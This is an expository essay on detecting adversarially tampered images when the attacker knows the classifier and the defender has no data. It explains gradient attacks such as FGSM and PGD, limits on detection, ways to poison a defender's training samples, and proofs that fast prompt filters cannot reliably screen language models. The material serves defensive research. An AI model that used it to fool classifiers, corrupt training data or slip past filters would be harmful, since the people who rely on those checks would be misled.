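# Detecting tampered inputs when the attacker holds the classifier and the defender has no data

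## The setting: what the attacker knows and what the defender lacks

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign", usually with a confidence score. Most classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. For more than a decade, researchers have known how to make such a network give the wrong label by altering an image so slightly that people cannot see the difference. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Some researchers try to make the classifier itself harder to fool. Others work on adversarial detection, which leaves the classifier unchanged and is meant to identify altered images so that someone can reject or re-examine them.

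Inputs travel from a source, such as a camera or a user's upload, to a pre-trained classifier (the target classifier). An attacker on this route (the input path) knows every parameter of the classifier, and alters some inputs (tampered inputs) while leaving others untouched (clean inputs). The defender must tell the two apart without any sample images to learn from. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) sets out this problem. It gives the defender several detectors trained by third parties and merges their outputs by a minimax rule.

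### How a small change misleads a classifier

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example. The network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a faint pattern to the photograph changed the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

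The pattern works because the attacker chooses the direction of each change. For each pixel value, the attacker uses the gradient of the classifier's error to find whether raising or lowering the value would increase the error, then moves it that way by a small fixed amount ε. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect by treating the network as roughly a weighted sum of its inputs. If the image has n values and the average size of a weight is m, the pattern shifts the sum by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of values even though no single value moves by more than ε. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01 and ε at 0.007, the sum shifts by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the sum by about 0.03, which is why ordinary noise does so little harm.

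Computing the gradient directly takes the classifier's parameters. An attacker who has them is a white-box attacker.

Current models are still vulnerable. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) used white-box access to Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to make it identify a dog in a photograph as a cat. They changed no pixel value by more than 1.6% of the full range. In 38.2% of their image pairs, the model's answers named the new object and stated that it was present and the original was absent. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows an altered image of a panda that commercial models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families all described as a dog. That attack did not use the models' parameters.

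There are many ways to produce such a change. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, test detectors against these families:

- Single-step gradient attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the panda attack: one gradient, one step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that its designers wanted speed and were not after the smallest change that works.
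- Iterated gradient attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps within the same overall limit and recompute the gradient each time. BIM starts from the image itself, PGD from the image plus some random noise.
- Minimal-distortion attacks. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) look for the smallest change that flips the label.
- Query-only attacks. Square Attack and HopSkipJump need no parameters. They send trial images to the classifier and adjust the change according to what comes back.
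- Spatial shifts. These rotate the image a little and slide it sideways or up and down.

The attacker also chooses which quantity a gradient attack increases. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which rises as the classifier gives less probability to the right class. Granese and colleagues (2022) add three more: the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance, which both measure how far the classifier's output has moved from its output on the clean image, and Gini impurity, which is highest when the classifier is most unsure. The choice matters to the defender because a detector trained on attacks that use one objective can be less accurate on attacks that use another, even if the algorithm is the same. On their toy problem of 600 points, a detector trained on cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on those attacks but 62% accurate on Gini attacks. The accuracy of one trained on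 Gini attacks fell from 87% to 63% when it was tested on cross-entropy attacks.

### The threat model

In the model of Granese and colleagues (2024), the attacker intercepts an input x on its way from the source to the classifier. With probability p, the attacker replaces x with an altered input x′. Otherwise, the classifier receives x unchanged. To create x′, the attacker picks one of K methods and searches for the input less than ε from x that does the most damage, as measured by that method's objective. The attacker cannot change the classifier itself.

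The meaning of the limit ε depends on the distance measure. Under the L∞ norm, it caps the change to any single value. Under L1 it caps the sum of all the changes, and under L2 it caps the straight-line distance. One of the test datasets is CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. If values run from 0 to 1, an L1 limit of 40 allows an average change of only about 0.013 per value. An L∞ limit of 0.5 lets every value change by half the full range, which almost anyone would notice. The tests include both limits, so the detectors face large changes as well as small ones.

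A multi-armed attack is one that draws on several methods. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a textbook problem about choosing between slot machines. In the formal model, the attacker picks one of K methods for each input, with equal probability. In most of the tests, the researchers instead apply a whole group of methods to the same image, which affects the scoring a good deal.

In the main tests, the attacker has no information about the detectors. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, note that the literature calls this the "zero knowledge" case, even though the attacker has the entire classifier. They also observe that an automated interceptor cannot know an image's true label. Such an attacker can make sure that the classifier's answer changes, but if the original answer would have been wrong, the tampering may correct it.

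Miller and colleagues separate interception from the case where the attacker supplies the image in the first place. With interception, an honest user is often waiting for the classifier's answer, which isn't so when the attacker is the source. Wrongly rejecting a clean input harms that user.

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's parameters | Knows all of them, cannot change them | Does not know them, cannot retrain or replace the classifier |
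| Classifier's output values | Can compute them for any image | Needs them for the detectors in the tests, though the model grants no access |
| Data | Sees each input on its way, without its true label | Has no samples, clean or tampered |
| Choice of method | Picks from K methods | Has detectors for some methods, does not know which one the attacker picked |
| The other side | Knows nothing of the detectors | Does not know how often the attacker tampers |

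### What having no data rules out

Without samples, the defender cannot train a detector. Supervised detectors learn from clean and tampered images, and even unsupervised detectors need clean ones to learn what normal looks like. For the same reason, the defender cannot retrain or adjust a ready-made detector.

The defender also cannot check the classifier. The usual test is to run a few thousand labelled images through it and count the mistakes, but the defender has no data. Certification, which means proving that no change below a certain size can alter the label, generally requires a large amount of data and a new classifier, as Granese and colleagues (2024) point out.

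The defender also cannot measure a detector's error rates. Measuring how often it raises false alarms requires inputs known to be clean, and measuring how much tampering it catches requires inputs known to be tampered. The defender sees live inputs, but they are not labeled as clean or tampered.

Granese and colleagues state that the defender has no access to the target classifier. Yet they define every detector as a function of the classifier's logits, the raw output values, one per class, that the classifier converts into probabilities. The four detectors in their experiments take only the logits as input, so a defender who received no output from the classifier could not run them. Elsewhere the paper says that the defender has no *direct* access, which probably means that the defender cannot inspect or change the classifier but gets its logits for each input.

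This assumption fails if the interface returns only the winning label. Logits also mean little apart from the classifier that produced them, so the third party that trained these detectors must have had the same classifier, or a close copy, and plenty of images to run through it. The detectors may be off the shelf, but they were made for this particular classifier. A detector that reads the image itself avoids this problem.

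Parts of this setting are common. Miller and colleagues describe paid machine-learning services where the customer sends in an example and gets back a label, and where the provider or its client owns the only good data for the task. The customer may have no realistic way of collecting a test set. Medical records raise a similar difficulty, since whoever trained a model on them may not be free to share them. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) deals with publicly available encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Its defender has the encoder but does not know which dataset it was trained on. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, list driving systems, content moderation and biometric gates as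 places where the defender cannot retrain the model, but their defender can read the classifier's parameters.

There are at least two ways an attacker can come to know more about a classifier than the people who rely on it. If a service runs a public model behind its own interface, an attacker who works out which model it is can download it, while the customer sees only its outputs. An attacker can also build a copy of a classifier by querying it. Miller and colleagues discuss work in which roughly ten thousand queries were enough to closely copy a commercial classifier, although they expect large networks to need far more.

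The total absence of data is probably the rarest condition in this setting, since most organisations could gather a few hundred images if they had to. The detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) needs neither the classifier nor any knowledge of the attack, but even it uses 200 clean images. Having no data at all is most realistic when a system is new or when privacy rules forbid keeping the inputs.

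### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a score from 0 to 1, which is the estimated probability that the attacker has altered it. The defender sets a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. Suppose ten inputs arrive. The five tampered ones score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and the five clean ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags four of the five tampered inputs, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 80%. It also flags the clean input that scored 0.70, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 20%. Neither rate can fall when the threshold is lowered or rise when it is raised.

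AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rates the scores without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random tampered input scores higher than a random clean one. Here, the tampered input scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of a tampered and a clean input, so the AUROC is 88%. Scores unrelated to tampering would give 50%.

The other common measure is the FPR at 95% TPR, which is the share of clean inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the tampered ones. With only five tampered inputs, the detector has to catch all of them. This requires a threshold below 0.35, which also flags the clean inputs at 0.70 and 0.40, an FPR of 40%. So the same ten scores look good on one measure and close to unusable on the other. The FPR is closer to what people sending clean images would notice. Calculating either measure requires inputs with known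 labels, which a researcher has and the defender lacks.

### The strict rule for multi-armed attacks

Both measures assume that each image has one tampered version. Granese and colleagues (2022) changed the counting rule to suit an attacker with several methods, and the 2024 paper adopts their rule. The tester applies every method in a group to a clean image, all with the same norm and the same ε, and discards the versions that fail to fool the classifier. The image counts as a true positive if the detector flags all the remaining versions, and as a false negative if it misses any. Clean images count in the usual way.

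The largest group has 13 versions of each image: FGSM, BIM and PGD with each of the four objectives, plus Square Attack. A detector that catches any given version 95% of the time would catch all 13 versions of an image only 51% of the time if its misses were independent, but 95% of the time if it always missed the same images.

The rule also changes how to interpret an AUROC, because a tampered image's score is now, in effect, the lowest score among its surviving versions. A detector that assigned scores at random would rank all 13 versions above a random clean image only one time in 14, so its AUROC would be about 7% instead of the usual 50%. For the L1 attacks, where the group contains only PGD with four objectives, it would be 20%. AUROCs from different groups are therefore not directly comparable.

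The rule is stricter than the threat model warrants, because only one version of an image reaches the classifier, and an attacker who knows nothing about the detectors cannot tell which version would escape detection. If the attacker picks a version at random, the expected detection rate is the average across the methods, which is never lower than the rate at which the detector catches every version. Granese and colleagues (2022) defend the rule as a worst case and argue that tests with a single known attack make detectors look better than they are. The worst case seems a sensible figure to plan on for a defender who cannot find out which method is in use. But a detector that does poorly under the rule may still catch most of the tampered inputs it receives.

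## How the information each side holds limits detection

Some limits apply to every detector. The simplest one holds even for a defender who knows exactly how likely each possible input is, both with and without tampering.

### The total variation bound

Let A be the set of inputs that a detector flags at a given threshold, P the distribution of clean inputs and Q the distribution of tampered ones. The true positive rate is Q(A), the probability of A under Q, and the false positive rate is P(A). The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all inputs x in A.

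The defender makes this sum as large as possible by putting into A every input that is more likely under Q than under P, and nothing else, since any other input would add zero or less. The maximum is the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV(P, Q). It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. So for any detector:

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q)

No detector that flags a fixed set of inputs can exceed the limit, whether it reads only the classifier's logits or merges the scores of ten others. A detector that decides partly at random can't exceed it either, because it only averages over several such sets.

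Suppose each input is a single number. Clean inputs follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker adds 0.5. The clean and tampered curves cross at 0.25, so the best detector flags everything above that. It catches 59.9% of tampered inputs and flags 40.1% of clean ones. The difference, about 0.197, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If half of all inputs are tampered, accuracy is one half plus half that distance, or about 60%, and no detector can do better on a single input. The AUROC is about 64%. To catch 95% of tampered inputs, the defender would have to flag about 87% of clean ones.

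Accuracy rises quickly if the defender can judge many inputs together. Suppose the defender knows that the attacker altered either all of 100 inputs or none of them. The average of the 100 values has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, so the same shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations. Flagging the batch when its average exceeds 0.25 is correct about 99% of the time.

In the threat model of Granese and colleagues, though, the attacker decides separately whether to alter each input, so tampered and untampered inputs can be mixed. The defender could still pool the inputs to find out whether anyone is tampering. If the attacker alters one input in ten, the average moves by only 0.05, and the defender needs about 10,000 inputs to reach the same 99%. Even then, the defender learns only that some inputs are tampered, and identifying which ones is as hard as before.

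Nobody can calculate the distance between P and Q for real images, because nobody knows either distribution. A small ε doesn't guarantee a small distance. If a camera produced only even pixel values, adding 1 to every value would be invisible to people, but it would make every tampered image detectable, and the distance would be 1. Whether tampering leaves such a trace depends partly on how hard the attacker tries to avoid it.

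### Why no detector can start from nothing

Now suppose the defender does not know P or Q. Some detector catches 90% of tampered inputs and flags 5% of clean ones when clean inputs follow P and tampered ones follow Q. If the distributions are swapped, so that clean inputs follow Q and tampered ones follow P, the detector still flags the same inputs, so it catches 5% of tampered inputs and flags 90% of clean ones.

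This holds for any pair of distributions. The gap between a detector's true and false positive rates in one world is the negative of its gap in the other. Its worst-case gap is therefore never above zero, and a coin toss that ignores the input does at least as well.

The limit on the size of the change doesn't rule out the second world, because any changes smaller than ε that turn P into Q can be reversed to turn Q into P.

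The defender can't determine which distribution is clean by watching the live inputs either. Suppose that in the first world P is clean and the attacker alters 10% of inputs, so that 90% of the stream follows P and 10% follows Q. In a second world where Q is clean and the attacker alters 90% of inputs, the stream is exactly the same, so a detector that learned from it would learn the same rule in both worlds. The defender could exclude the second world by knowing that tampering is rare, but the threat model doesn't grant the defender that knowledge about the attacker.

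In the panda example, the second world is one where cameras produce pictures that already contain the adversarial pattern and the attacker removes it. People would dismiss this possibility only because they know something about cameras and trust that the classifier is mostly right on ordinary photographs. A defender without labelled images has to take someone's word for the classifier's accuracy.

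In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, Barni and Tondi (2013) decide against scoring a defender by the worst case over all possible sources, because in the worst case the normal and abnormal data come from the same source and no meaningful decision is possible.

A detector that works "without data" always relies on information from elsewhere. The ready-made detectors of Granese and colleagues rely on what third parties learned from their own images. The detector of Krakover and colleagues uses a few clean images and a model that other people trained on a vast number of captioned pictures. A secret key that the source shares with the defender is also outside information. Anyone choosing a detector should probably ask where its information came from and whether it fits the inputs that will arrive.

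Knowledge the defender takes from elsewhere can also be wrong. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, point out that an attacker can learn about a model by sending it ordinary queries, while a defender often has to assume what adversarial examples look like. An attacker can then produce examples that violate this assumption, as Carlini and Wagner did against several detectors in 2017.

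### When both sides know the source

Barni and Tondi studied partial knowledge through a series of games between a defender and an attacker. The defender receives a sequence of n symbols, such as coin tosses or pixel values, and must decide whether it came from the normal source, X. The attacker starts with a sequence from another source, Y, and alters it to pass as output from X, changing each symbol by at most L on average. Both sources are memoryless, so each symbol is independent of the ones before it.

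In the simplest version, both players know X and Y exactly. The defender must keep the probability of a false alarm below 2^(−λn), where n is the length of the sequence and λ is a positive number fixed in advance, so false alarms must become exponentially rarer as the sequence gets longer. The payoff is the probability that the defender misses the attack, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower. Barni and Tondi also restrict the defender to counting how often each symbol occurs, without regard to order.

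The limit on false alarms almost entirely determines the defender's best rule. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the observed frequencies from the probabilities of X. It is the sum, over all symbols, of the observed frequency times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between that frequency and the symbol's probability under X. X produces a sequence with those frequencies with a probability of roughly 2^(−nD), so raising an alarm when D is below λ would make false alarms too common, while raising one when D is above λ stays within the limit. The defender should therefore raise an alarm whenever D exceeds λ, apart from a small correction that vanishes as n grows.

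This rule is the defender's best choice whatever the attacker does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The attacker can predict it, and the only sensible reply is to use the allowed changes to bring the frequencies as close to those of X as possible. Neither player can gain by switching strategy, so this pair of strategies is the equilibrium. The defender's rule does not depend on Y, so to play perfectly the defender needs to know what clean data look like and nothing about the attack.

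Whether perfect play is good enough depends on how far apart the sources are. In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014), Barni and Tondi measure this with the earth mover distance, which is the smallest average distortion needed to turn one distribution into the other by changing symbols. If the distance between X and Y is greater than L, the defender can make both kinds of error exponentially rare. If it is L or less, no positive λ achieves this, however long the sequence.

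Suppose X is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and Y is a fair coin. If changing one toss counts as 1, the distance between them is 0.2. An attacker who can alter 20% of the tosses can turn enough tails into heads to make the fair coin look like the biased one, so the defender cannot tell them apart. Random errors in 20% of the tosses would not have this effect, because a fair coin with random errors still lands heads half the time.

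When changes are measured by their square, Barni and Tondi's formula gives a distance of 0.25 between the two bell curves 0.5 apart. This is the squared change an attacker makes by moving every value from the shifted curve back by 0.5. In the earlier example, 100 inputs were enough for 99% accuracy because the shift stayed in place. If the attacker is allowed to change the values enough to remove the shift, even a million inputs wouldn't help the defender.

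The defender in these games looks only at symbol frequencies, but for memoryless sources a more sophisticated test would do no better, at least if the attacker has to respect the distortion limit only on average. The attacker can turn Y into X one symbol at a time, using the transport plan with the lowest average distortion and choosing at random wherever the plan maps one symbol to several. The output then has exactly the distribution of X, so the total variation distance between them is zero and, by the first bound, no detector can tell the two apart.

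Barni and Tondi also treat a limit L on the largest single change, as in the L∞ norm. The attacker then wins if some plan turns Y into X without moving any symbol further than L. The attacker can find such a plan by sorting the values of X and Y and matching them from lowest to highest. The choice of norm can greatly affect how much distortion the attacker needs. If X always produces 0, while Y produces 0 in 99% of cases and 100 in the rest, an average change of 1 is enough to hide the difference, but under L∞ the attacker must be able to change a value by 100.

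The games don't fit the interception setting exactly. In that setting, the attacker starts with a clean input and could pass any detector by leaving it alone, but has to fool the classifier while still making the input look clean. One can treat Y as the output of the attacker's usual method and L as the further change available for disguise, though the disguise must not undo the attack. Images are also far from memoryless, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A detector can exploit that resemblance, so a small distance between pixel frequencies doesn't prove that tampering is undetectable.

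*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) changes the payoffs instead. The attacker receives a reward from an attack even if the defender detects it, but incurs a penalty for being caught. The defender must then choose among thresholds at random, and the attacker imitates only the kinds of normal behaviour that give it the highest payoff. Here too, both players know the distribution of normal behaviour.

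### When the defender has only samples

In the 2013 game, neither player has that knowledge. Each has only a training sequence of N symbols sampled from X, and the defender must keep false alarms below the limit for every possible source X. The payoff is the same as before.

The defender can no longer compare the test sequence with X itself, so the best rule is to pool the test and training sequences and measure how far each is from the pooled frequencies. The defender adds the two divergences, weighting the training sequence's by N/n, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds λ, again apart from a vanishing correction. The total measures how poorly both sequences fit the single source that best explains them. This rule is again a dominant strategy, and the attacker replies by making the total as small as the limit on changes allows.

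The total is always smaller than the divergence from a known source with the same frequencies as the training sequence, because the pooled frequencies lie between those of the two samples. Suppose the training sequence has 70% heads and the test sequence 50%:

| Training tosses for each test toss | Evidence against X, in bits per test toss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.113 |
| X known exactly | 0.126 |

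With λ at 0.1, only the last two rows would trigger an alarm. As the training sequence shrinks relative to the test sequence, the evidence falls to zero, and Barni and Tondi conclude that the defender will then always accept the test sequence as normal. A defender who has no samples and must guarantee few false alarms for every possible source can do no better than never raising an alarm.

For any fixed λ, more sources are indistinguishable from X when it must be learned from samples than when both players know it, which helps the attacker. But the 2014 paper shows that the attacker's advantage fades as λ approaches zero, provided the training sequence grows in proportion to the test sequence. A source is then indistinguishable from X if the earth mover distance between them is at most L, as before. Learning from samples makes the errors shrink more slowly but doesn't change which attacks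 the defender can eventually detect.

The set of sources that the defender can't reliably tell from X is the same whether the attacker has the defender's training sequence or an independent sample. An attacker with the same sequence can work out the defender's rule exactly, while one with an independent sample has to estimate it and may succeed less often.

### When the attacker corrupts the samples

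If a defender without clean samples collects some from the input path, the attacker can tamper with those too. Barni and Tondi (2017) work out how much damage this can do in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*. Their attacker first corrupts the defender's training sequence, by adding fake symbols or replacing genuine ones, and then alters the test sequence as before. The defender knows what share of the training sequence is fake, but not which symbols are fake.

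The payoff is still the probability of a miss, but the defender must now keep false alarms rare for every possible corruption as well as every possible source. The best rule is to raise an alarm only if no corruption the attacker could have made would explain how the sample differs from the test sequence, which makes it easier for the attacker to avoid detection.

Suppose coin X lands heads 30% of the time and coin Y 70%. The genuine training sequence has 30 heads and 70 tails. The attacker adds 40 heads, so the defender sees 70 of each. The defender knows that 40 of the 140 tosses are fake, but they could be heads, which would leave the 30 heads and 70 tails expected from X, or tails, which would leave the 70 heads and 30 tails expected from Y. The sample doesn't favour either explanation, so the defender can't reject a test sequence from Y, even one that the attacker hasn't touched. This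 is the swapping argument again, with fakes making up 40/140, or about 29%, of the sample.

Replacing genuine tosses takes fewer fakes. The attacker turns 20 of the 70 tails into heads, and the defender sees 50 of each. The original could have been 30 heads and 70 tails, or the reverse. A corrupted share of 20% is enough. (The paper prints 10% for this example, but its own formula gives 20%.)

In general, if the total variation distance between X and Y is δ, the attacker can blind the defender by adding fakes until they make up δ/(1 + δ) of the training sequence, or by replacing a share δ/2 of it. Neither share exceeds one half, and both shrink as the sources get closer. For the two bell curves, with values rounded to a fine grid, δ is about 0.197, so it is enough to add fakes until they make up 16.5% of the sequence, or to replace just under 10% of it.

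Below these levels, corrupting the training data still reduces the share of test tosses the attacker has to alter. With clean training data, an attacker facing the 30% and 70% coins has to alter 40% of the test tosses to go undetected. If 10% of the training sequence is fake, that share falls to about 29% when the attacker has added the fakes and to 20% when the attacker has replaced genuine tosses.

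Interception is closer to replacement, because the genuine input never arrives. In the games, the attacker can inspect the whole sample before choosing what to replace, which someone altering inputs as they pass can't quite do. But the defender in the games also has an advantage, which is knowing what share of the sample is corrupted. In the setting of Granese and colleagues, the defender doesn't know this share, so a sample of live inputs seems a poor substitute for a clean one unless there is a separate reason to believe that tampering is very rare.

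### Information advantage in reinforcement learning

All these games give the attacker knowledge of the normal source, or a sample from it. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) study the case where the attacker has to learn the source and the defender is learning too. The defender is a program controlling a physical system, such as a robot or a power plant. The attacker first listens in to learn how the system responds, then cuts the connection, feeds the controller fake sensor readings and steers the system elsewhere.

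The controller has no explicit model of the system. It has learned by trial and error to estimate how much future reward each action brings in each state, with rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. On average, the estimate for an action should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If the readings are invented, the next states occur with the wrong frequencies, and this equality may no longer hold.

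The detector averages this mismatch separately for each combination of state and action, and raises an alarm if the largest average exceeds a threshold. Let ε̄ be an upper limit on the error in the controller's estimates (this has nothing to do with the ε that limits changes to an image). With genuine readings, the average mismatch is at most (1 + γ)ε̄, so that is the threshold. Under attack, it is at least Φ − (1 + γ)ε̄. Here Φ is the smallest drift, over all combinations of state and action, that the errors in the attacker's model cause in the expected reward and future value. The detector is therefore reliable if:

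Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε̄

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition. With γ at 0.4 and an error of 0.1, for example, Φ must exceed 0.28. If the attacker interferes only a quarter of the time, the averages move a quarter as far, and Φ must exceed 1.12. The condition is necessary and sufficient for this detector to guarantee detection without false alarms, whatever policy the controller follows. Another detector might still work when the condition is not met. Φ can be zero even when the attacker's model is wrong, if the errors leave the expected reward and future value unchanged.

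Rani and Franceschetti prove that for any detection method, the defender's learning time must grow at least in proportion to the attacker's. Their detector achieves this rate, but the proportionality factor can be large. It grows as (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 when γ is 0.4 and 3,610 when γ is 0.9.

The result was tested on a simulated random walk with 11 positions and three actions, with 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. A roughly straight line separated the combinations where the defender usually detected the attack from those where it usually didn't. The theory covers systems with a finite number of states, and its guarantees hold in the limit of long observation.

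The advantage in this result concerns knowledge of the normal system. For a classifier, the equivalent is knowledge of the source of clean inputs, which is different from knowledge of the classifier's parameters. The attacker has the advantage here too, because both sides can observe the inputs, but only the attacker knows which are genuine and can learn from them what clean inputs look like. The attacker also has much less to get wrong, since it only alters real inputs slightly instead of inventing them.

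Rani and Franceschetti note that defenders facing an attacker who knows the system completely have turned to private randomness, such as a hidden watermark in the control signal.

### When the information is there but too costly to use

The limits described so far apply even to a defender with unlimited computing power. A defender might also have enough information to detect an attack but be unable to process it in a reasonable time.

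Marro and Lombardi compare the difficulty of attacking a classifier with that of making one robust. They consider ReLU networks, a common type of neural network built from additions, multiplications by constants and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The attacker must decide whether some input within ε of a given one gets a different label. A proposed answer is easy to check because it takes only one run of the classifier. Problems with this property form the class NP, and the attacker's problem is among the hardest in it (NP-complete).

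The defender has to decide whether there are permitted parameters for which no input within ε gets a different label. Even checking a proposed answer is hard, because it means proving that no attack exists. The problem is therefore in a higher complexity class, Σ₂ᵖ, and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is among the hardest in that class, even if the network has to be robust on only one input. If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, making a network robust is strictly harder than attacking it. This assumption is widely believed and extends the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

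The proof covers the worst case, using networks constructed to encode logical formulas, and leaves open how hard the problem is for networks that people actually train. Attacking is also hard in the worst case (NP-complete), yet simple gradient methods routinely succeed. In Marro and Lombardi's tests on small networks, seven such methods together overestimated the smallest change that flips the label by only 2% to 5% on average. They still think the asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences, and point out that in logic, problems of the defender's kind are much harder in practice than problems of the attacker's kind. Their argument seems plausible, but it relies on an analogy.

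The theorem is about training a robust classifier, a related but different task from detecting tampered inputs. A reduction by Florian Tramèr turns a robust detector into a robust classifier. However, that classifier is extremely slow, so hardness results about efficient classifiers don't automatically apply to detectors.

Checking inputs as they arrive reverses the asymmetry between attacker and defender. For each input, Marro and Lombardi propose running an attack on the defender's own classifier and flagging the input if any point within ε of it gets a different label. If an attacker changed an image's label by moving it less than ε, the original image is still within ε of the altered one, so an exact search will always catch the attack by finding the original or another point with a different label. Evading the check with larger changes is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, while running it is only NP-hard.

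The check needs no sample images, which suits a defender without data, but an exact search generally requires the classifier's parameters. The check also flags every clean input that an attacker *could* have changed. For example, it would flag the unaltered panda photograph. On a classifier as fragile as GoogLeNet, it would probably flag most inputs.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) studies filters for language models. A prompt filter reads each request before it reaches the model and blocks those that would lead to harmful answers, so its job resembles a detector's. The filter's builder can query the model during training but lacks full access to the model's parameters when the filter is in use.

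The main theorem applies to any source of harmless prompts that has enough variety. For each such source, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. This is true even though the total variation distance between the two sources can be large, and a slow enough filter could separate them. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are problems that are quick to set but take a long computation to solve.

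Two further theorems rule out every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They rest on weaker or more standard cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model that cooperates with the malicious user, through a shared secret in one case and a public key in the other. Another theorem, on filters that read the model's answers, holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but the standard of harm, like the model, can be chosen to suit the proof.

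These existence results show that there are models no fast filter can protect, but not that any model in use today is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may be contrived, but they answer that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed purely theoretical until attackers used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything. It does not establish their broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, if that is read as a claim about how often filters fail in practice.

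The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is also less natural for image classifiers. Ball and colleagues justify it by asking why anyone would keep an untrusted language model if they had a trusted filter of equal power. But an image classifier may be small and need little compute, so the defender could use a detector many times its size. The main theorem doesn't apply to such a detector, though the total variation bound does, and the detector would still need a source of information about clean inputs.

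## Checking the classifier and the input path instead of the input

A defender who can't judge whether an image looks tampered may still be able to check whether it has changed since it left its source. This check relies on a secret key, so it needs no samples of clean images. Other checks can show whether someone has altered the classifier.

### Authentication codes and signatures

The simplest tool is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. It works like this:

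1. The source and the defender agree on a secret key, for example when a technician installs the camera.
2. For each image, the source runs a standard algorithm on the key and the image file. The result is a tag, often 128 bits long, which the source sends along with the image.
3. The defender runs the same algorithm on the key and the file that arrives, and rejects the image if the result differs from the tag.

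An attacker who changes the file needs a new tag and can't compute one without the key. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. A billion guesses a second for a hundred years would give the attacker about a 1 in 10^20 chance of success. Knowing the classifier's parameters doesn't help, and neither does switching attack methods or making a smaller change.

The total variation bound still holds, because the tag is now part of the input. Clean inputs arrive with a valid tag and tampered ones almost never do, so for a defender with the key, the distance between the two distributions is close to 1.

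A tag stays valid when the attacker records an image and resends it later, so the source should include a counter or the time in the data it tags. A tag also doesn't stop the attacker from damaging every image. The defender will notice the damage, but the honest user doesn't get an answer until an intact copy arrives.

Anyone who can check a MAC can also create one, so MACs suit only parties who trust each other. A digital signature avoids this limitation by using two keys. The source computes a hash of the file, a short digest that in practice no other file shares, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. Recipients usually learn who owns a public key from a certificate, a statement signed by an organisation they already trust.

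Both tools also flag harmless changes. If a server along the way shrinks or recompresses the image, the check fails. To avoid this, the server would have to verify the original and sign its own version, and the defender would then have to trust the server.

A valid tag or signature proves that the file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the signer was honest. It also doesn't detect an attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign before the camera takes the picture, or who alters the image after the defender has checked it.

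### When it is reasonable to assume cryptography away

Miller and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume standard cryptographic defenses against interception are unavailable. Research on detection often leaves this assumption unstated. The threat model of Granese and colleagues also depends on it, because a message authentication code computed at the source would expose practically every altered input.

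The assumption is reasonable when the defender has no influence over the source. A service that accepts photographs from the public can't install a key in everyone's camera, and some older devices can't sign anything. It is also reasonable when the attacker has broken into the source device and can alter images before the device signs them. Cryptography also doesn't help if the attacker is the source, since the attacker will sign the tampered image.

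A detector is much harder to justify when one organisation runs both the cameras and the classifier, because ordinary encrypted web connections already authenticate everything that passes between their two ends. The organisation should probably secure that connection before it looks for a detector, and make sure no relay decrypts the images and passes them on unprotected.

### Provenance records

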